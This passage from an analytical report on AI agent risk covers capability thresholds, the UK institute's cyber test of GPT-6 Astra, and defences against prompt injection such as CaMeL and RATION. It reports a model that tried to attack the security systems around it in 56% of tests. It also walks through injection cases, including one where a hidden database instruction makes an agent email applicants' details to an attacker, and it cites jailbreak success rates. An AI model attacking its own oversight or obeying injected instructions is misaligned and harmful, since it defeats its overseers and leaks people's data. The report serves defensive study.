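The third project, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), covers industry standards, shared protocols and research on security and identity for agents. A related project is about how an agent should prove its identity and how its owner should grant it permissions. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reported at a November conference that the project's concept paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses. NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the agency will now publish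 material and take comments on a rolling basis. This work could help an assessor find out exactly what an agent can reach, but it doesn't rate how dangerous that access is.

On 9 November NIST (2026) also released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. It sorts attacks by features such as the attacker's goals and knowledge, so it would help with the second task in SP 800-30, which is to list what could happen. None of these projects yet provides a rating for an agent's autonomy or tool access. A company that wants one has to take it from a private method such as AIRQ or write its own.

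### Limiting an agent's privileges

Government advice is much firmer on reducing access than on rating it. In May 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its counterparts in allied countries published guidance on agentic AI that recommends limiting agents' privileges. NIST's essay for the May meeting similarly suggests that organisations give an agent only the access it needs and review its permissions regularly.

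NIST also suggests granting privileges only for a limited time. This works well against a thief who steals the assistant's password, because the password soon stops working. It does less against prompt injection, because the assistant reads a malicious email when an employee asks for a summary, and its access to company files is likely to be on at that moment. To prevent the theft of those files, the company would have to withhold the assistant's permission to send external email while it is reading, and make sure no hidden instructions remain in its memory when the permission returns.

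## Capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, also rate a system before they credit any controls. They rate what the model can do, whereas US federal agencies rate the damage a breach could do. A capability threshold is a level of ability that the developer defines in advance. The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, and sometimes before training it further.

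METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these thresholds as capability levels that would pose severe risk and require new, robust mitigations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The theft of a client list through the email assistant would do far less harm than that, even if it ruined the company.

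### From a test result to a decision

A developer tests a model for a dangerous ability and compares the results with the threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer puts the required safeguards in place and judges whether they are good enough. OpenAI went through these steps with GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026.

OpenAI's highest threshold is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

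Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

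The benchmark results come from the version for approved security users, presumably because the ordinary version would have refused some tasks. Refusals would have lowered the score even though the model was no less capable.

OpenAI acted before it had all the results. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and then required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as at release, so OpenAI also applied its strictest security rules to Astra's training and testing. It had already paused some training for two weeks, partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

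The tests and the threshold are fairly specific. The final judgement is much less so, because "sufficiently" has no number attached.

### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, gave each model two scores for every type of danger, one before mitigation and one after. Both scores used the same four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its scores after mitigation were medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if they were high or lower.

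OpenAI's post-mitigation scores had the same weakness as a composite score. A model that couldn't write a serious exploit and one that could but refused might both score medium after mitigation, and OpenAI could have released both. Their pre-mitigation scores would differ, but the release rule used only the post-mitigation score.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, dropped the post-mitigation score. OpenAI now compares capability with a threshold and describes the safeguards in a separate report. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that safety will increasingly depend on having the right safeguards in the real world. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new version was clearer about how tests and mitigations relate.

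The new version also removed the two lower levels, so a model just below High now has the same status as one that can barely write code. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, says the lower levels may have had little practical effect, since any decent new model would be at least Medium, but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous different models were.

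### The versions in force in late 2026

OpenAI still uses version 2 of its framework but said in August 2026 that it would revise it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4.

| Developer | In force since | Capability levels | Main document on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | High and Critical | Safeguards report |
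| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels in some domains | Safety case |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Mostly in its recommendations for the whole industry | Risk Report |

Google DeepMind defines critical levels as those at which a model could pose severe risk without additional mitigations. Inherent risk ratings often lack a stated baseline of this kind. Google DeepMind (2025) says it uses early-warning tests and applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. It also explicitly decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

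Anthropic's policy used to have the firmest link between thresholds and safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version matched capability levels with required mitigations, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic loosened that link in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The current version begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and the Risk Reports. The AI Safety Levels now appear only in an appendix.

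A Risk Report considers capabilities and safeguards together, so it is closer to an estimate of residual risk than a threshold is. It probably also describes the actual danger better. But outsiders can more easily check whether a company kept a promise to pause at a certain capability level than whether its overall risk assessment was reasonable.

### The AI Security Institute's test of Astra

British government testers have since supported OpenAI's Critical rating. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes how three OpenAI models performed against a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy has no weakness planted for models to find, so a model must discover its own way in.

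Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, at 95% confidence. The models also formed and tested their own theories about the network and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier tests. This fits OpenAI's condition about attacking a well-protected target when given a general goal, and the institute says the results support the Critical rating.

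The result does not show how likely a criminal with an ordinary OpenAI account is to break into a company. The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and says the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits. The network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. They had no login details, but their access was roughly that of an attacker with a foothold inside the company. The network had no cloud systems or real users, so it offered fewer ways in but also less to search.

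The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this test required. The results are a floor only for capability. If the safeguards work, the released models could pose far less risk than the test suggests. The test can't show whether they work, because it was run with them off.

Switching the safeguards off was still the right choice for measuring capability. With them on, a run could have failed because the model was unable to find a way in or because it refused to look. A model that only refused might still find a way in for someone who later got around the refusals.

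Testing the same model with and without safeguards shows what each layer contributes. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, did this for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The report covers one version with full production safeguards, one without the classifiers (separate programs that detect dangerous conversations) and one with no biological safeguards. The full version always refused a set of requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, but an early version without the classifiers rarely refused them.

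The model itself had therefore almost stopped refusing such requests, but the classifiers hid the change, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed it. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

### What OpenAI says about the safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one section on capabilities in the categories the company tracks and another on safeguards and the threats they are meant to stop. A reader can therefore see that the model is Critical without first accepting OpenAI's opinion of the safeguards.

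OpenAI says its safeguards must prevent malicious people from using the model for serious attacks and catch any harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. To counter misuse, it trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers on conversations and looks for abuse afterwards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker can keep trying, as with the email filter. An attacker who tried twenty independent jailbreaks would have an 83% chance of getting at least one past the refusals, though the classifiers might still stop them. OpenAI did not report in its announcement how often all the layers fail together, which matters most for judging residual risk.

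OpenAI also limits who can use the most dangerous abilities. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told *The Guardian* it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. Approved security users get a version that refuses less, but OpenAI still monitors them. In this report's terms, this is a restriction on user access. It makes misuse by strangers harder, but its effectiveness depends on the vetting, and an approved user's account could be stolen.

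To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence, though a model that recognises a trap may behave better there than elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate section on models that reason about how testers are judging them. OpenAI also runs monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop it automatically, although models are becoming harder to monitor this way.

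OpenAI says, based on later tests, that the safeguards in its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but the agents were running without them at the time. The claim is mainly a reason to keep safeguards on during research, because a developer's own tests can be the most dangerous place to use a model.

### Who decides that the safeguards are enough

Companies mostly make the final judgement themselves. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group advises on which safeguards a model needs and whether they are good enough. The company's leadership makes the decision and can act without the group, and a committee of the board can review leadership's decisions.

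Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a designated internal body must approve a safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Anthropic's policy covers external review in detail, including how to select reviewers and what access they get, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

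The company that paid to build a model also decides whether it is safe enough to sell, which is a conflict of interest. Outside testers reduce the problem by checking some of the facts. For example, SecureBio's finding led OpenAI to fix a weak layer of safeguards before release. But neither SecureBio nor the AI Security Institute decided whether the safeguards as a whole were sufficient.

The frameworks also don't give an independent panel a clear standard to apply. The critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance is enough, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Two honest reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence about Astra without either breaking a rule.

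OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns by trial and error. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A written argument would give reviewers specific claims to challenge, but they would still need to know how much risk is acceptable.

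### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide how strong controls must be. The developer first states its risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity. It then chooses key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of danger such as a model's score on a hacking test. It pairs each level of a risk indicator with a level of a key control indicator, which measures how well the controls work. If the model reaches the risk level, the controls must reach the matching level to keep the risk within the tolerance.

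Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance a year that criminals use its model to cause a disaster. The numbers in the table are invented and based on the assumption that at most one attack a year could succeed.

| Key risk indicator: test networks the model can break into | Yearly chance of disaster without controls | Key control indicator: share of attacks the controls must stop |
|---|---|---|
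| None | 0.5% | No minimum |
| Some weakly defended ones | 5% | 80% |
| Nearly all hardened ones | 20% | 95% |

In the last row, controls that stop 95% of attacks leave a risk of 20% × 0.05 = 1%, which just meets the tolerance. If the controls stop only 90%, the risk is 2% and the developer can't release the model.

This is more precise than asking whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. It also avoids the main problem with OpenAI's original scores, because better controls never change the risk indicator. A reader can see both how capable the model is and how strong its controls need to be.

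The middle column is the hardest to fill in because nobody has enough data to know whether a model that can break into a test network creates a 20% or a 2% chance of disaster. If the true figure were 40%, controls that stop 95% of attacks would leave a 2% risk, twice the tolerance. The table would still be useful, because critics could dispute the 20% directly instead of guessing what the company had assumed.

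The control indicator also needs good tests. To be 95% confident that the controls stop at least 95% of attacks, a developer would have to try 59 independent attacks and see every one fail. To be equally confident that they stop at least 99%, it would need 299. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers about as skilled as the testers.

A company could use the same method for a deployment. For the email assistant, the risk indicator could be whether it reads strangers' email while it can also open confidential files and send data outside the company. The control indicator would be the share of test attacks that the filter must stop. If no available filter stopped that share, the company would have to remove one of the permissions.

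### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer must identify and analyse the serious risks from its model, and decide whether each one is acceptable before going ahead. The developer must define measurable risk tiers, at least partly in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some of the model's abilities, the model may improve afterwards, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

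That margin allows for the possibility that tests underestimated a model scoring just below the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the AI Security Institute says it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. According to METR, seven developers' policies commit them to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, while twelve cover accountability.

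In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices match the Code and a Californian law. It follows the Code's sequence, with separate sections on analysing risk, deciding whether to accept it, setting tiers and choosing mitigations. Its tiers cover cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. They include manipulation although OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in 2025.

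The Code also asks developers to consider what makes a model dangerous besides its capabilities, including the tools it can use, the level of human oversight and the number of users. These factors are closer to the access and deployment conditions that companies rate.

It does not set a risk tolerance, however. The developer chooses its own criteria and makes its own decision, as under the voluntary frameworks. The main difference is that it must explain its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

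### Thresholds compared with deployment ratings

A developer does not know where its customers will use a model, so it has to consider what the model could do in many settings. OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that can do serious damage "with the right tools and access". A company deploying the model knows what tools and access it has given the model.

| | Capability threshold | Deployment rating |
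|---|---|---|
| What the assessor rates | A model that has suitable tools | A system with the tools and permissions it really has |
| What changes the rating | The model reaches a new level | Anyone changes the model, a tool or a permission |
| Usual attacker | The user | Anyone who can influence the system, including a stranger |
| Harm that counts | Severe harm to society | Any harm the company cares about |

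A model rated Critical would keep that rating inside the canteen-menu bot, which can only read out the menu. The email assistant could run on a model far below every threshold and still send the company's files to a stranger. *EchoLeak* showed that a real office assistant had this kind of flaw in 2025, but OpenAI did not treat any of its models as High in cybersecurity until February 2026.

Ratings based on thresholds also change in steps. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in about 36% of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, and at about 39% of the cost. Both models are rated Critical, so the rating doesn't reflect the improvement. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so a much stronger successor would get the same rating.

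The developers' misuse safeguards are mostly designed for cases where the user is the attacker. Refusals, vetting and account bans make sense if the danger is a criminal typing requests, but vetting a company's staff would not stop a stranger from emailing instructions to the assistant. A request to find a document and send it to someone also looks like ordinary office work, so a safeguard against cyberattacks may not block it.

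Developers work on prompt injection mostly outside their capability thresholds. The GPT-6 Astra system card covers it in the robustness chapter and the threshold assessment in a separate chapter on preparedness. A company choosing a model for the email assistant should probably read the robustness chapter first.

The Critical rating is still useful to such a company, because it is a good reason to retest any sandbox the model runs in.

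### The case for and against thresholds

Thresholds are useful because a developer writes them down before it knows how a model will perform. Once a company has built an expensive product, it has strong reasons to decide that the product's abilities are not so dangerous. OpenAI published its definition of Critical more than a year before it tested Astra, so outsiders could compare the results with the definition.

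Developers can test models against capability thresholds before anyone suffers harm. FAIR needs loss data, which doesn't exist for a type of disaster that has never occurred. But a developer can test today whether a model can break into a protected network, and a government institute can repeat the test.

The main objection to capability thresholds is that capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who can use the model, what it can reach, how many people try to misuse it and how well the victims defend themselves. The critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* thought that misuse through a developer's own service was a relatively small danger, because people would probably notice small attacks before large ones and the developer could withdraw the model. That argument is weaker when attacks are fast. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run against Zero Energy took 5 hours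 and 18 minutes, so a serious attack could be over before anyone had investigated a smaller one.

A definition can also focus on the wrong ability. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is about automating attacks, and the same critic pointed out that a model could give human hackers enormous help before it automated anything. A developer could follow its framework exactly and still release such a model without the safeguards that the High threshold requires.

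A company can also easily change commitments it writes for itself. Anthropic dropped its firmest ones in February 2026, and OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This is defensible, since one careful company may not reduce total risk much if its rivals carry on, but it makes thresholds least reliable when competition is strongest.

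Thresholds would also not cover weaker models with wide access, even if every developer kept to them. OpenAI may begin to cover access. It said in August that its revised framework would better reflect "the environments in which they [future models] operate". The security rules it introduced after the Hugging Face break-in already include removing shared services and reducing standing privileges, which limit what a model can reach whatever its capability.

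## When removing a capability works better than adding a control

OpenAI's decision to reduce standing privileges after the Hugging Face break-in follows an old principle of safety engineering, which is to remove a hazard if possible and guard against it only if not. The principle is a good default, but it doesn't account for the drawbacks of removal. Companies usually grant a permission because someone wants to use it, and sometimes adding a control is less of a burden than giving up the permission.

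### Removing a hazard before guarding it

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant held many tonnes of hot, flammable liquid. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, later argued that engineers worked hard to control such stocks but rarely asked whether a plant needed them. "What you don't have, can't leak," he wrote. Engineers call this approach inherently safer design.

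Under ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, designers first try to remove a hazard by changing the machine itself, then add guards against the hazards that remain, and rely on warnings and instructions last. Guards can break, and operators sometimes take them off to work faster. For the email assistant, the same order would mean first removing its ability to send email outside the company, then adding the filter, and relying last on a prompt telling it to keep files inside the company.

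Computer security has a similar principle called least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies it to agents with the advice "Constrain authority to the task at hand". In its example, an invoice agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The agent may have permission to pay that vendor that amount, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. An injection filter wouldn't help because there is no attacker.

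Least privilege removes only what the job doesn't need, so it usually has little downside. Inherently safer design can also involve reconsidering the job itself. For example, the company might decide that employees should send their own email. That would take up their time, so the company has to weigh that time against the risk removed.

### A break-even rule

A company can compare its options by adding two yearly figures for each one:

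Total cost = loss that remains + cost of the remedy

A company that adds a control mostly has to pay for it and run it, while removing a capability mostly means giving up the benefit it provided.

The FAIR example had 1,000 hostile emails a year and a loss of $50,000 per successful attack. With the existing filter, the loss was $1 million a year against attackers of all levels and $10 million against strong attackers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that removing outside sending prevents 95% of the loss and gives up $300,000 a year of benefit. The remaining 5% comes from false summaries and poisoned drafts. Suppose also that a better filter costs $100,000 a year and raises resistance strength from 98 to 99.5.

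| Option | Attackers of all levels | Strong attackers | All levels, but each loss is $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1 million | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Better filter | $250,000 + $100,000 = $350,000 | $2.5 million + $0.1 million = $2.6 million | $25,000 + $100,000 = $125,000 |
| No outside sending | $50,000 + $300,000 = $350,000 | $0.5 million + $0.3 million = $0.8 million | $5,000 + $300,000 = $305,000 |

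Removing the capability and adding the filter cost the same against attackers of all levels. Against strong attackers, removal is $1.8 million a year cheaper because the filter still lets 50 attacks through. If each loss is a tenth as large, the filter is much cheaper than removal, but doing nothing is cheaper still. A company would miss this if it compared only the two remedies.

The general rule is that removal beats the control when:

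Present loss > (benefit given up − cost of control) / (share of loss removal prevents − share the control prevents)

This assumes that removal prevents more of the loss than the control does. In the example, the filter prevents 75% of the loss against either group of attackers, so the break-even point is ($300,000 − $100,000) / (0.95 − 0.75) = $1 million.

By the same arithmetic, the company should do nothing if its losses are below about $133,000 a year, buy the filter if they are between $133,000 and $1 million, and remove outside sending if they are above $1 million. If the filter also stops three quarters of the attacks that still cause harm after the removal, the company should do both when losses are above about $2.7 million. Against strong attackers, doing both would cost $525,000 in total, compared with $800,000 for removal alone.

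The result for the filter depends heavily on its resistance strength, which is hard to measure. If the true figure is 99 instead of 99.5, the filter's total against attackers of all levels rises from $350,000 to $600,000. Attackers who adapt could push the total much higher. The weakest figure for removal is the $300,000 for lost convenience, which the company has to estimate because it doesn't appear on any bill. A sales manager who likes the feature may say it is worth $1 million. The company could check the estimate by turning off outside sending for one team for a month and counting the extra hours the team's work takes.

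The FAIR Institute suggests that security staff put a similar question to the board: "Do we fund the controls, or do we limit the agent's access?" In its example, an agent produces a $2 million productivity gain, and the expected loss is $5 million without controls and less than $100,000 with them. Suppose that limiting access would prevent the whole loss but also give up the whole gain. Ignoring their cost, the controls are the better choice if they prevent more than 60% of the loss. The institute's figures imply that they prevent more than 98%, so funding them would still be the right advice even if the institute had greatly overestimated their effect. But if the limited agent kept half of the gain, the controls would have to prevent more than 80% of the loss.

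### The Agents Rule of Two and partial removals

A company can often remove part of a permission and keep most of the benefit. Meta's Agents Rule of Two is useful for finding such options. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
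- it changes things or communicates externally

Meta describes one way to limit each property of its hypothetical Email-Bot. The bot could read email only from trusted senders, work without any private data, or send messages only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

The office assistant would lose much of its value if it couldn't read email from new customers or open company files. Restricting recipients is more promising. Suppose nine tenths of the benefit of outside sending comes from messages to existing clients. An allow-list of those clients would give up only $30,000 a year. It might prevent 90% of the loss instead of 95%, because an attacker sometimes controls a client's mailbox. The remaining loss of $100,000 plus the $30,000 in lost benefit would total $130,000, compared with $350,000 for either the better filter or a complete removal. *The Framing Gap*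 (2026) notes that an allow-list doesn't need to recognise an attack, since it checks only the destination. However, it also blocks some legitimate traffic.

Meta counts human approval as meeting the rule, though it acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Since approval is a control, two agents that follow the rule can have very different exposure. The rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and Meta gives no test results for the rule.

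Some restrictions apply only part of the time. Meta describes an agent that starts by browsing the internet without private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a fixed policy that removes external email and web requests whenever an agent could also read the company database. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* that Microsoft is adding controls that grant access for each task and tighten it as an agent's risk rises. Temporary restrictions preserve more of a capability's benefit than permanent ones, but if a risk score is too low when a restriction is needed, the agent keeps the permission.

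The Rule of Two can also fail when several agents work together. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes one agent that reads untrusted email, another that reads private records and a third that can make payments. Each agent follows the rule on its own. But if the first two pass text to the third, an outsider's instructions and the private data both reach an agent that can act on them. An assessor can find such cases by drawing the agents as a network and tracing where untrusted text and private data can travel. The team breaks the rule if both can reach any agent that can change something or send data out.

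### CaMeL

Other designs leave the agent's permissions in place but stop untrusted text from deciding how the agent uses them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the best known. It divides the work between two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. The reading model handles untrusted material but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the data against security policies before passing it to a tool.

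If an employee asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's email and send the summary to Julie, the planning model writes the steps, including the recipient, without reading the email. Hidden instructions in the email could corrupt the summary, but they can't add another recipient, even if the reading model followed them completely. CaMeL therefore reduces the attack surface rather than only trying to detect attacks, as a filter does.

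The drawback is that the planning model has to write the whole program before the email is read. If the employee says "do what the supplier asks", the model has almost no information to plan with. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentDyn* with 60 open-ended tasks, in which the agent had to change its plans as it learned more. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks when nobody attacked it, and 38% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but none of the four models they tested completed any of the tasks.

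CaMeL had appeared to reduce usefulness much less on an older benchmark, AgentDojo, where Li and colleagues found that only 6 of 97 tasks need this kind of replanning. In *The Framing Gap*, CaMeL stopped every attack and kept 90% of the agent's usefulness, but the task was to summarise web pages whose content didn't affect the plan. A company should therefore look at its own tasks before relying on a published figure. CaMeL is well suited to sending a weekly report to a fixed list of people, but probably not to handling customer complaints.

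Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models. On 112 professional tasks that required several agents, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a separate security benchmark, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%.

Most of that security gain came from older models. CaMeL cut the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. On this benchmark, a company using GPT-5.5 would lose a good deal of work for no measured security gain. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and that attackers who adapt have had some success against every frontier model tested so far. CaMeL could still be worth the lost work to a company that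 expects such attackers.

CaMeL's protection also doesn't carry over from one agent to the next. In one experiment, three agents each used CaMeL, and the user asked to have a summary of job applicants' details sent to Julie on Slack. Someone had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the instruction as data. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data separately. No attack then succeeded, and the completion rate on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

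### RATION

RATION (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) narrows an agent's permissions for each task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to email a report to Alice in at most two messages. Before the agent starts, a language model uses the request to set Alice's address as the only permitted recipient and two as the maximum number of emails. RATION also uses past runs of similar tasks to set thresholds for the number of actions and the amount of text the model processes, and it permits only the tools those runs used. Ordinary software then checks every action. It blocks any that break a fixed limit, and prompts the agent to reconsider if it passes a threshold.

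Du and colleagues compared RATION with other defences on four benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 for DTap and GPT-4.1 for the other three. Tool Filter is a simpler defence that starts by choosing the tools a task needs and removing the rest. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of tasks the agent completed under attack.

| Benchmark | No defence | Tool Filter | CaMeL | RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
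| DTap | 38.7% / 65.7% | 11.2% / 27.3% | 28.4% / 58.3% | 16.5% / 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% / 55.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 1.1% | 1.4% / 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% / 58.2% | 3.4% / 23.8% | 0.2% / 42.8% | 0.0% / 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% / 47.5% | 9.5% / 47.5% | 19.0% / 44.5% | 0.0% / 59.0% |

RATION has the best balance on all four and is the only one of the three that never reduced the number of tasks completed under attack. Most of its protection comes from narrowing permissions. On the telecom part of DTap, the limits from the user's request cut the attack success rate from 42.3% to 14.7%, and the list of permitted tools then cut it to 6.4%. The thresholds did not reduce it further there, but they cut it from 5.9% to 1.4% on AgentDyn.

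On DTap, Tool Filter stops 5.3 more attacks in every hundred than RATION, but without an attack it completes only 29.0% of tasks, compared with 80.4% for RATION. If one task in a thousand is attacked, Tool Filter is the better choice only when a successful attack costs more than about 9,700 times what a completed task is worth. For example, the two would almost tie if each theft cost $50,000 and each completed task was worth $5.

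RATION is weaker against attackers who know how it works. On the telecom tasks, attacks optimised against it succeeded up to 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for fixed attacks. Du and colleagues found that the optimised attacks mostly worked by changing the descriptions of the agent's tools. Restoring the trusted descriptions before each run cut the rate to 1.2%. The researchers, several of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, were testing their own system. The past runs also came from the same benchmarks as the test tasks, so RATION may do less well in an office where people keep asking for new things.

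### Controls that cost little, and controls that cost a lot

The best recent case for adding controls comes from *LivePI* (2026). Its two-layer defence reduced the attack success rate to 0% on the paper's own tests. On 123 ordinary tasks, it had a review rate of 0.89% and a block rate of 0.11%. If a control works that well, a company has little reason to give up a useful permission. But the tests used an existing set of attacks and did not include attackers who adapt.

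Other controls sacrifice as much benefit as removing the capability would. In the AgentDyn tests, the ProtectAI filter reduced GPT-4o's completion rate from 53% to 0% even without an attack. Li and colleagues explain that the filter couldn't distinguish malicious instructions from helpful ones, such as a web page's request to log in first. A company should therefore add the cost of lost work to the price of a filter. If the better email filter cost the company $200,000 a year by holding back genuine messages, its total would rise from $350,000 to $550,000, and removing outside sending would be cheaper.

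### Removing an ability from the model

A developer can also remove an ability from the model itself, for example by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Training a model to refuse is a control, because the model keeps the ability.

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried data filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the previous model had scored 33%.

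The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 points), and the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. How much the cut helps depends on which tasks the model now fails. If failures are random, an attacker can try again, and at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time. If the model now always fails on the hardest targets, trying again won't help, and the cut helps more than it appears to.

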